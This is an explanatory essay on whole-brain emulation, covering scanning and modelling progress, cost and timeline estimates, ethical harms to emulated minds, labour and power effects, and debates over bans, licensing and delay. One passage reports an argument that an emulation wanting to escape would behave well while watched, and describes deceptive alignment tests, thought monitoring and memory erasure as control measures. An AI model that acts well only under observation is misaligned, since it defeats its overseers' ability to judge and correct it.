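# Restricting the development of whole-brain emulation: bans, licensing, funding limits and treaties

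## What is whole-brain emulation, and how far has it come?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology that would reproduce a particular brain's structure and dynamics in software, closely enough for the copy to behave as that brain would, with its memories, skills and habits. The human version is often called "mind uploading". Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons, but the estimated cost of mapping a brain has fallen so far that some neuroscientists now expect a human emulation within a few decades.

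### Emulating a brain and imitating a person

The field's vocabulary goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) adopts its main distinction, between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. For instance, an emulation at the level of neurons and synapses would ignore the motion of individual molecules, and nobody knows yet whether that level is detailed enough.

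A chatbot that imitates a person is a simulation, not an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which will pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, since many different brains could have written the same pages. More data improves the imitation, as Schons points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but the underlying mechanism stays the same. A language model starts with random parameters, which training adjusts until its predictions match a body of text, while an emulation starts with measurements of brain tissue.

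How much biological detail a model needs to count as a brain emulation is partly a matter of convention. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a baseline called a "minimal brain emulation", which requires, among other things, a complete and verified connectome (a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them), a diversity of cell types, interacting neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and full plasticity (the changes in synapses and neurons that underlie learning and memory). They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. A working copy of one part, such as the visual cortex, would be a partial brain emulation. A model that meets the baseline is only a candidate, because researchers must still test its accuracy by comparing it with the animal.

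### From tissue to running software

The first stage is to preserve a brain and scan it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope, which resolves individual synapses. This process destroys the brain. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer so that light microscopes can image it, and preserves molecular labels that electron microscopy mostly loses.

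Researchers have mapped the brain's wiring most completely in small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, there are about ten connectomes of the worm *C. elegans* and several of the adult fruit fly, and researchers are proofreading a map of the larval zebrafish brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimeter, about 0.2 percent of the whole. The largest piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimeter, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

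The second stage, building a functional model, means working out the rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time. A connectome shows which neurons touch, but it does not directly show how strongly one drives another, how quickly each recovers after firing, or how the contact changes with experience. Modelers therefore write equations for each neuron with adjustable parameters and set those parameters from recordings of living animals. In practice, some of this work has to come before the scan, because a dead brain has no activity to record.

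Recording neural activity is the weak point. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell precision. According to Schons, the best coverage so far is about 80 percent in larval zebrafish, 50 percent in *C. elegans*, 2 percent in mice, 1 percent in fruit flies and practically nothing in humans. He thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry, using rules learned in smaller animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this approach, but describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

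The third stage is to run the model on computers, ideally with a virtual body that supplies sensations and carries out movements. Simulations have advanced much further in size than in accuracy. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 effort at Fudan University in China that simulated about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, at 1/120 of natural speed. The team had no human connectome, so it extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. It gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The run showed that a supercomputer can hold a human-sized network of simple neurons, but it has almost no bearing on whether anyone can copy a particular human brain, because the data needed for that are still missing.

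### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long, is the standard example of why a connectome is not enough to emulate a nervous system. John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, with roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, after some 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through electron micrographs. No program today reproduces the worm's full range of behavior, which includes searching for food, following temperature gradients, sleeping and learning to avoid harmful smells. A lack of computing power cannot explain this, since Schons notes that a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons.

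Zanichelli and colleagues give several biological reasons. Many of the worm's neurons send graded signals, whereas most mammalian neurons fire all-or-nothing spikes. Only a small subset of the worm's ion channels have been measured electrically, so modelers borrow values from other species. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, signaling molecules that can act outside the synapses, and a wiring diagram doesn't show this signaling. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals traveled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the anatomy would not have predicted. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, and White's diagram combined data from several worms rather than mapping a single one.

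Existing models reflect these gaps. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produces basic crawling, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated nervous system sends signals to the body and receives no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds that feedback. It models 136 neurons in detail, and its simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag but does little else. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biophysics. Their networks could forecast the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend they measured holds, extending that to around two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

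Skeptics argue that if decades of work on 302 neurons have not produced a convincing digital worm, larger brains are out of reach. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to study. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, and the projects that tried to model it had little money. This explains the missing recordings reasonably well. The argument is weaker for chemical signals, because larger brains also use hundreds of neuromodulators that researchers can barely measure, although worms may depend on such signals more heavily than mammals do.

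### Where the field stood in late 2026

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, completed in September 2025, is the first full review of the field since the 2008 roadmap. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post of 28 January 2026, credits more than 45 expert contributors. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably below 5,000 even with neighboring specialties included. By its measures, the effective bandwidth of neural recording has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. It also acknowledges that the field has no agreed test for whether an emulation is good and no settled view of which biological details a model can safely omit.

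The most successful model so far is of the adult fruit fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It links more than 125,000 digital neurons using FlyWire, a connectome from a Princeton-led project. Each neuron's firing depends on its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether those connections excite or inhibit. The researchers fed artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to begin feeding, and it did comparably well on a grooming circuit. This was a better result for a connectome with simple rules than the worm's history suggested. Still, as Schons notes, most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model did not fly, learn, court or sing.

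In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had given this brain a body. Its cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". A video showed a simulated fly walking, rubbing its front legs together and drinking from a bowl. Engineers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne had developed the body, NeuroMechFly v2. The new element was the link between brain and body. Sensory signals entered the model brain, activity spread through the connectome, and motor commands drove the body.

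Outsiders could not inspect that link. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that Eon had published code on GitHub for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but had not released the code connecting it to the body. NeuroMechFly can already walk and groom using its own control methods, so without that code nobody outside Eon can tell how much of the movement in the video came from the connectome and how much from the body's controllers. Futurism cited 95 percent accuracy for the 2024 model's predictions of motor behavior, but that model had no body, so the figure cannot apply to the walking fly in the video.

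Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and, eventually, a human one. Wissner-Gross argued that after the fly the question for the mouse is "one of scale, not of kind". Futurism's reporter doubted this, noting that a mouse has over 500 times as many neurons, and questioned whether a human emulation is possible at all. The available data support the doubt. The fly team started from a finished connectome, but no mouse connectome exists. The fly model also lacks the learning and most of the chemistry that the field's own baseline requires. If Eon's demonstration holds up, it is best described as a partial success at the third stage, built on an incomplete version of the second.

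A very different project is also described in terms of copying brains. Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years to train an AI model. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding it, but Stanford would not disclose the amount. The team had yet to recruit anyone, and Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that it was waiting for approval from the university's review board.

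Volunteers will lie in a powerful MRI scanner, which locates brain activity to within about a millimeter, and wear a helmet that picks up the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond timing. Neither instrument can detect single neurons, and no brain tissue will be examined under a microscope. The model will learn to predict activity and behavior across many people. In the terms above, it is a simulation, and its method is closer to that of a language model than to that of the fly model. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a similar model that Stanford Medicine researchers and collaborators have already built for the part of the mouse brain that handles vision. This "digital twin" learned from recorded activity to predict how neurons respond to images.

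The project's leaders hope to narrow the gap. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as rich behavior, will have finer resolution than its data, fine enough to rival invasive recordings. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, and one obstacle is that many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same coarse signals. The Transmitter reported open questions about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. A rule against "digital models of the human brain" would cover this medical research project, but a rule about scanning preserved brains would not.

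### The price of a mouse connectome

The sharpest recent change is in expert estimates of the first stage's cost. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. In January 2026 Schons compared the Trust's figures with his own.

| | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Schons, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | included in total |
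| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | included in total |
| Total cost | about $7.2–21.3 billion | about $100 million |
| Time | up to 17 years | about five years |

On these numbers, the price has dropped by a factor of between 70 and 210. Human proofreading made up more than 95 percent of Wellcome's total, so nearly all of the saving has to come from reducing that work. Schons credits three developments. Expansion microscopy can now enlarge tissue twentyfold, which makes neurons easier to image and trace. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, has developed protein barcodes that make each neuron light up in its own color, so software can match broken fragments. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, traces and proofreads neurons with much less human help.

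The new figure of $100 million is an ambitious projection. It works out to about $1.40 for each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons, whereas Schons's own guide from October 2025 put the current cost above $1,000 per neuron. Nobody has yet combined the three techniques on a whole mouse brain. Even if the estimate proves several times too low, however, a wealthy donor could fund a mouse connectome, which previously required the budget of a major international program. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons and would need correspondingly more equipment and computing.

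### How long until a human emulation?

Schons thinks a human emulation will probably arrive within a few decades, but he does not expect one within a few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, also puts a human emulation a few decades away, and gives three to eight years for the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. Anton Arkhipov, the Allen Institute scientist in the article, co-authored the 2025 report that Schons led, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the two forecasts were independent.

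Other researchers emphasize how much remains to be done. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a synapse-level map of a human brain as far beyond present technical and economic means. In a 2025 article featured in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, a neuroscientist writes that such a map may be possible in a few decades but would accomplish little by itself, because each neuron constantly adjusts how it works and a model would have to capture that too. Earlier forecasts have a poor record. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a team could build an artificial human brain within ten years. The European Union later committed about a billion euros to his Human Brain Project, more than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter against its approach, and a writer who had followed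 the effort concluded in Scientific American that the ten-year plan had perhaps been a pipe dream all along.

Progress in AI could make any of these dates wrong. Automated tracing has already considerably reduced the cost of scanning, and better AI might help with the harder job of inferring function from structure. It might also make emulation less relevant. A 2026 analysis, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, finds that most of the technology's value lies in a scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature, which implies that advanced AI would otherwise arrive first. None of these writers attaches a probability to a year. Together, their views suggest that a human emulation is very unlikely within ten years, but leave open when one might come after that, or whether it will ever work. Scans of whole mouse brains could come much sooner.

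### Four instruments

Governments and funders have four main ways to restrict such work, and each suits some of the three stages better than others. A ban (a legal prohibition with no planned end) or a moratorium (a temporary halt) could apply to any stage, though scanning a human brain in order to emulate it and running the emulation are the easiest acts to define. Licensing, which makes an activity unlawful without prior permission, suits scanning and running because a regulator can find the laboratory or the computing facility. It is poorly suited to the second stage, building a functional model, which is mostly ordinary neuroscience and software. A funding restriction, in which a funder refuses to pay for certain work or sets conditions, could limit both scanning and model-building for as long as they depend on grants and donations. It would do little to stop a company that can pay for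 its own computers. A treaty would work indirectly, by committing states to impose one of the other three restrictions at home and to let others check that they have done so.

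## What harms would restrictions be meant to prevent?

People who want to restrict brain emulation worry that emulations could be harmed, and that a society full of them could harm everyone else. Nobody can check either worry against experience yet, so the arguments rely on thought experiments and on comparisons with animals, patients and workers. The harms would also arise at different stages, so a rule aimed at the wrong stage could halt useful neuroscience without preventing the harm.

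### The emulated mouse

Animal emulations will almost certainly come before human ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* notes that part of their appeal is that virtual laboratory animals might replace live ones. If the virtual animals can suffer, replacing live ones would prevent much less suffering than it seems to.

Later writers build on an argument in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) by Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. Emulators aim to copy a brain's causal structure as well as its behavior, so if they succeed, the software should also have whatever depends on that structure in the animal. This may include pain, depending on open questions such as whether a mind consists only in how its parts interact or also in what they are made of. Sandberg thinks nobody can settle these questions beforehand. Researchers will therefore have to decide how to treat an emulated animal before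 they know its moral status, that is, whether it matters for its own sake and they can wrong it.

Sandberg's answer is the principle of analogy. Researchers should assume that an emulation may have the same mental life as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly, until they have evidence that it doesn't. In his best-known example, he wrote that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching a simulated one. Unlike the principle, which concerns the mouse's possible mental life, this argument concerns the character of the person doing the pinching, so it would hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing.

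In an article carried by MacSurfer, Sandberg described evidence that might override the assumption. If the electrical activity inside the model looked nothing like the animal's, the simulation would be too inaccurate to worry about. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that there was no consciousness, though he found that case closer to worrying. By this standard, the 2024 fruit fly model gives little cause for concern, because most of it stayed silent during its feeding test. Sandberg did not want to end emulation experiments.

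If an emulation is treated like the original, it will also be neglected wherever the original is. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. An emulated mouse with the same legal standing as a real one would therefore get no protection from that law.

### Attempts that go wrong

The first human emulations will probably work badly. Because there is no agreed test of quality, an early version could be confused, in pain or mentally ill without anyone intending it. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, argues that if it is wrong to "pull the plug" on a human in some condition, it is equally wrong to do so to an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories might then have to maintain a growing number of emulation "patients", at considerable expense, without learning anything from them.

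The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a moratorium, compared the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental disabilities in a passage that Gizmodo quoted. He argued that no ethics committee in a democracy would approve creating such infants for research, but that the machines would have nobody to represent them on any committee.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her initial settings are averages across those brains, and she starts out incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and it takes about another million before she can think coherently. If she has experiences during that period, nobody knows what they are like, because her brain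 states fall outside the range neuroscientists have studied in people.

Partial emulations are harder to judge. The principle of analogy gives no clear answer for a working copy of the visual cortex with no body and nothing that processes pain, because it has no natural counterpart whose treatment could serve as a guide. For a whole-brain emulation like Emma, Bradley and Saad think that leaving out the pain system to prevent suffering would probably harm her by impairing her ability to function, and make her less useful.

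A stored scan cannot suffer because it is only data, and the tissue it came from was already dead. To prevent suffering, a restriction would have to stop people from running models that might be able to suffer, or control the conditions under which they run them. A ban on scanning would help only by cutting off the supply of models.

### How much caution does doubt justify?

One reply is that a simulation feels nothing. The philosopher John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulation of pain might likewise involve no one being hurt. Chomanski describes a more biological version from Eric Mandelbaum, in which consciousness may arise from the way brains pass information back and forth between electrical and chemical forms, and may need that particular hardware. An emulation of neurons and synapses would then not be conscious, however closely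 it matched the brain's behavior.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold by contrast that the right computation can produce experience in silicon as well as in biological tissue, and that a sufficiently accurate human emulation would be conscious. Expert opinion leans their way but is not settled. Bradley and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which about 50 percent of philosophers of mind accepted, or leaned toward accepting, consciousness in future AI systems, while 22 percent rejected it or leaned toward rejecting it. In a separate survey of consciousness scientists, 67 percent thought machines could be conscious and 12 percent thought they could not. Both questions were about machines in general, and someone who doubts that a chatbot could feel anything might be less doubtful about a working copy of a brain.

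Bradley and Saad argue that uncertainty about Emma's moral status is reason enough for caution. They think it reasonable to put the chance that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more. They also think that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to put the chance that she matters about as much as an ordinary human below 1 percent. Even 1 percent is far above the risk that the public accepts from airlines or drinks companies. The risk is multiplied by the amount of experience at stake, since the company runs Emma for about ten million subjective years during one stage of testing. At a 1 percent chance, that counts as 100,000 years of human experience, or 1,250 lifetimes of 80 years.

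These enormous quantities depend on hardware that does not exist. Emma's ten million years pass in just under two calendar years, which would require a combined speed about five million times that of a living brain. The Fudan simulation ran far slower than a living brain. For a single slow emulation, the case for caution rests on the 1 percent alone. That argument is much less dramatic, but it still seems enough to require some care.

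There are other objections to the inference. Bradley and Saad concede that expected value need not decide every question, and philosophers disagree about how small a chance must be before a careful person may ignore it. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, attribute a little of it to extremely simple systems, so a rule protecting anything with some chance of consciousness could cover a lot of ordinary software. It is also unclear whether consciousness is the right test. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe ongoing disputes over whether it is necessary or sufficient for moral status.

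If emulated mice could replace live ones in some experiments, a ban would also prolong the suffering of live animals in those experiments. But developing the emulations may itself require painful experiments, a point that Bradley and Saad credit to Sandberg. Nobody has estimated the net effect on suffering. Uncertainty about what an emulation feels is a good reason to regulate how people run one, but a weaker reason to ban the research.

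### What could happen to an emulated person

Suppose instead that a human emulation works well. Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively suggest two principles: if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, neither should have lower moral status because of the material it runs on, or because of how it came into existence. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* supports a similar conclusion by arguing that one being deserves less consideration than another only if some relevant difference between them explains why, and that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any such respect. These principles apply only once someone has established that the experience is the same; until then, Sandberg's principle applies.

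An emulated person would be very easy to harm. In passages that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg notes that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter the emulation, or copy it without leaving a trace. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, so running a second copy of a mind in pain doubles the pain. They add that software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a person.

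Deletion is less straightforward, because if an identical copy survives, it isn't obvious that anyone has died. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping saved states of early AI systems so that their makers can compensate them later. Bradley and Saad are doubtful about backups for Emma, because every revived copy is another person created for the company's purposes, and nothing guarantees that the company will keep the files. They would consider deleting a whole copy a serious wrong in most circumstances.

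Bradley and Saad mainly argue that attempts to make emulations safe would produce more of these wrongs. AI developers use "alignment" to mean making a system's goals fit human values. Testing whether Emma is aligned requires tricking her, because if she wanted to escape, she would have good reason to behave well while she knew she was being watched. The company leads her to believe that she has escaped, watches what she does, and erases her memory and adjusts her brain if she chooses badly. It also monitors her thoughts and keeps her from developing abilities that might make her dangerous. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in all: deceiving Emma, monitoring her, stunting her development, creating her for use, destroying her, making her suffer, brainwashing her, exploiting her, confining her, and denying her any political voice. They add that an unfamiliar mind might suffer in ways that humans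 cannot imagine.

The company could defend itself by making Emma's life pleasant enough to outweigh the bad parts. Bradley and Saad answer that doing someone a favor does not entitle you to punch her, and that pleasure given to the finished Emma does nothing for the earlier versions that the company deleted. They also doubt that companies would pay for it, given how few customers pay extra for humanely raised meat. The company might instead argue that a less scrupulous rival will otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, the companies create that race themselves.

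This is a strong argument about Emma, but she is a special case because she is a blend of thousands of people and her makers spend millions of subjective years shaping her into someone useful. A faithful emulation of one decent, well-informed volunteer would start with that person's values and might need far less reshaping. Bradley and Saad do not claim that Emma is typical, or that nobody could align an emulation ethically. Their argument applies most strongly to developers who alter emulations heavily to make better products. Even a faithful copy of a trustworthy person could be dangerous if it ran very fast or in large numbers, so confinement and surveillance would remain problems.

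Chomanski thinks the decisive question is whether people would abuse their power over an emulation. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that one man permanently holds a remote control for the child's moods, personality and life. Accepting would be fine if everyone were perfectly just, but monstrous in a world of sadists. The real world lies between the two, so he rejects both complete freedom and an outright ban. A ban would give up the benefits and might leave the business to unscrupulous black-market operators. On this view, a restriction should limit what an owner can do to a running emulation and control who may copy it, edit it or switch it off.

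### Does the original's consent bind the copy?

A volunteer can agree to a scan of their brain after death. Whether that agreement covers what later happens to the emulation depends partly on whether the emulation is the same person. Bostrom and Shulman believe that emulation can be a form of survival, comparable to waking from a coma. In that case, the emulation is the person who agreed, and Chomanski suggests that people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure. If the emulation is a new person, it did not agree and could not have been asked before it existed.

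Even if the person survives as an emulation, consent they signed earlier cannot settle every question about how they may be treated. Volunteers in medical research may change their minds, and no decent legal system would enforce a contract to become a slave. Copying makes the problem worse, because ten copies of one volunteer would live separate lives, and some might want to stop while others wanted to continue. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies could share certain rights and responsibilities, such as those attached to intellectual property or a reputation, but a shared obligation to work would go much further.

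The emulation could give its own consent once it was running. Bostrom and Shulman would require this for work by any AI capable of informed consent, but they warn that it is not a reliable safeguard, because a developer could engineer the AI to be willing. Even without such engineering, if one volunteer in a thousand would happily work without pay, a business could copy only that one and create a huge exploited class whose members had all agreed.

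Bradley and Saad also argue that Emma cannot consent to the process that makes her capable of consenting. Nor can she give informed consent while her safety tests depend on deceiving her. If one version of her agrees, that is little evidence that the next version would, because the company will have altered her mind in between. Paying her would be better than not paying her, but she could not look for another job or easily spend the money.

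The scanned person's consent can therefore justify the scan, but not everything an owner later does with the emulation. Any rule based on consent would have to let the emulation refuse after it starts running, and specify what happens if it does. The emulation could be paused, but a permanent pause is hard to distinguish from death.

### Cheap labor and lasting power

Economists have reason to expect emulations to multiply. Training a skilled human takes decades, but once someone has emulated that human, another worker with the same skills costs only the computer time. The economist Robin Hanson develops this argument at length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is his abbreviation for an emulated person.

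Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour and an emulated accountant costs $3 an hour to run (both figures are invented). Each extra copy earns its owner a profit of $37 an hour, so the owner and competitors make more copies. As the supply grows, the wage falls, and copying stops being profitable only when the wage is close to $3, which is too little for human accountants to live on. Cheaper computers would push the wage even lower.

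Bradley and Saad draw on Hanson for this mechanism and several details of Emma's working life. Her owners reset her to the state in which she works best, usually one in which she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a good vacation. They also plan to create short-lived copies of her that solve one piece of a problem, report the answer and end.

In his book, Hanson forecasts what would probably happen if emulations arrived before other forms of human-level AI, but he does not present the forecast as a case for a ban. In his account, total output grows extremely fast, and humans who own property or shares could live well even after their wages collapsed. People who own nothing would depend on charity or public support. The forecast also assumes that emulations are the cheapest way to do the work. If other AI systems can do it for less, wages could fall in the same way without emulations,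 and restricting emulation would not protect jobs.

Copying would also strain public institutions. Bostrom and Shulman note that a universal basic income becomes unaffordable if anyone can create new recipients at will, and that one person, one vote stops working if a party can mass-produce its supporters. They would allow a state to limit the political power of illegally copied minds, even if those minds had the same moral status as everyone else. Bradley and Saad, however, count disenfranchisement among the wrongs done to Emma. A government that doesn't control copying in advance might have to choose between treating the copies unfairly and letting whoever made them win elections.

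The most serious social harm is concentrated power. A ruler normally depends on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, but could replace them with copies of one loyal person, tested for obedience. Bostrom and Shulman warn that technologies like this could make despots harder to overthrow and reduce their need to satisfy anyone else. Conquest could also become more tempting, because an attacker who replaced a population of digital workers without damaging the computers would gain a working economy.

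Such control could last indefinitely. Human dictators age and their successors often change course, but an exact copy of a mind committed to a rule could enforce it for as long as the hardware lasted. Bostrom and Shulman also see benefits, since the same method could protect minority rights or keep a peace treaty in force. But they want societies to avoid making permanent choices early, particularly ones that would remove the desire to reverse them.

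Most of their propositions concern digital minds of every kind, so a rule for brain emulations alone would leave the same routes to power open through other AI. A ban could also make matters worse if it stopped private laboratories but exempted military or intelligence agencies, because it would leave the technology with the organizations best placed to misuse it.

### Matching each harm to an activity

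Each of these harms comes mainly from one or two activities, and a restriction can prevent a harm only if it affects those activities. For example, a funder can refuse to pay for a scan but has little influence over a company that already has one and wants to sell copies.

| Harm | Activity at fault | What a restriction would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering in animal, partial or failed human emulations | Running | Test runs without safeguards against suffering |
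| Use of a person's brain without permission | Scanning | Scans without valid consent |
| Editing, deception, confinement or deletion | Running | Unchecked control by whoever owns the computer |
| Theft of an emulated person | Copying, selling | Unauthorized copies and trade in them |
| Forced or engineered labor | Running, selling | Work that the emulation cannot refuse |
| Collapse of wages | Copying, selling | Unlimited copies for hire |
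| Concentrated or permanent power | Copying, running | Mass copying of loyal minds by one group, including a state |

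## Would slowing brain emulation reduce risk or increase it?

Any restriction that works will delay brain emulation, which would change the conditions in which those harms could occur. Emulations that arrived in 2070 would run on much cheaper computers than emulations that arrived in 2050, under different laws and alongside different AI systems. Some writers conclude that the technology should come as early as possible, while others conclude that nobody should work toward it. Most of the dispute depends on a few factual questions about computers, neuroscience and AI.

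### Cheaper computers

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) makes the main argument against delay, concluding that emulation looks safer if it happens sooner because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needs a whole supercomputer, only a handful of emulations will exist for years, and governments can watch what happens and respond. If computing has become very cheap by then, whoever has the first working emulation could start thousands of copies in the same week.

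Suppose the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and a ban on scanning human brains delays the first emulation by ten years without slowing the computer industry. The price would halve four times during the delay, so each dollar would buy 16 times as much computing. A company that could have started with 100 emulations would start with 1,600 instead. A twenty-year delay would multiply the number by 256. If prices halved only every five years, the ten-year delay would multiply it by four.

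How much this matters depends on what an emulation costs to run now. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates about $40,000 an hour for one human emulation, against roughly $200 an hour for a senior professional. After ten years of falling prices, the emulation would cost $2,500 an hour, still more than twelve times the professional's rate. The two would meet after nearly eight halvings, or about 19 years. On these figures, an emulation that worked today would have little effect on the economy, but after a two-decade delay it would cost no more than the professional. The gap could last longer, because the estimate depends mainly on the memory needed to hold the synapses, and memory may not get cheaper as fast as processing.

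The argument also assumes that something other than computing power is holding the field back. Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. For each one, he randomly drew the computing power an emulation would need, a project budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and the years that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived once computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Computing came last in 56 percent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

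When computing was the last technology to be ready, $1 million bought at most one emulation when emulation first became possible, because the project had started as soon as it could afford a big enough computer. Sandberg regards $1 million as roughly the price at which an emulation begins to compete with a human worker. When neuroscience or scanning was last, computers had become cheaper in the meantime, so $1 million often bought many emulations at once, usually fewer than 1,000 but in extreme cases billions.

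These percentages depend heavily on the model's inputs. With a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of the futures and computing in only 32 percent. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses. But the field now looks more like the cases in which neuroscience comes last. The Fudan team has already run a human-sized network of simple neurons, while nobody knows the rules that real neurons follow as they learn. If that remains true, each year of delay means more cheap computing will be available when the first emulations are built.

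### Time to prepare

One objection is that a delay also gives people time to prepare. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an essay on Hanson's forecast, treats the decades before emulation as a chance to decide whether it is a good idea. Legislatures could decide who may copy an emulated person, and courts could decide whether an emulation can own property or refuse work. This work is slow, so it would be much better to start before the first emulation is running.

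Delay helps only if people use the time, though, and they tend to prepare for things they can see coming. *Whole brain emulation*, an assessment by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, counts advance warning among the technology's advantages. Animal emulations should come first, which would give society some notice. A moratorium that also stopped the animal work would remove that notice. If researchers then resumed with better tools and far cheaper computers, they could move from worm to human much faster than they would have without the moratorium.

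A related concern from Sandberg's model is that if neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough may come suddenly, after a long period in which outsiders had concluded that the field was making no progress. If computing is the last obstacle, researchers can show that their methods work on small brains for years before anyone can afford to emulate a large one.

So a delay does the most good if it holds back human emulation, lets the animal demonstrations continue and comes with a definite program of legal work. Without that program, a delay has little benefit to offset the drawback that computing gets cheaper in the meantime. No study compares the sizes of these two effects, and I doubt that anyone could measure them well, since that would require predicting how quickly parliaments respond to a technology that does not exist.

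### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They consider this weaker than their first suggestion and more dependent on circumstances. If laboratories already hold scans of many people when someone works out how to run them, the first emulations could be a varied population. If scanning is the last step to succeed, a few brains may serve as templates for very many emulations, according to Sandberg's model. That outcome is closer to the danger of one group mass-producing copies of a single loyal person.

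This suggestion conflicts with the wish for a gradual arrival. If brain scans are finished before anyone has a functional model, emulation has to wait for neuroscience, and breakthroughs then come suddenly, when computing is plentiful. Stored scans are also easy to copy, so a thief could take a person's brain data decades before anyone can run it.

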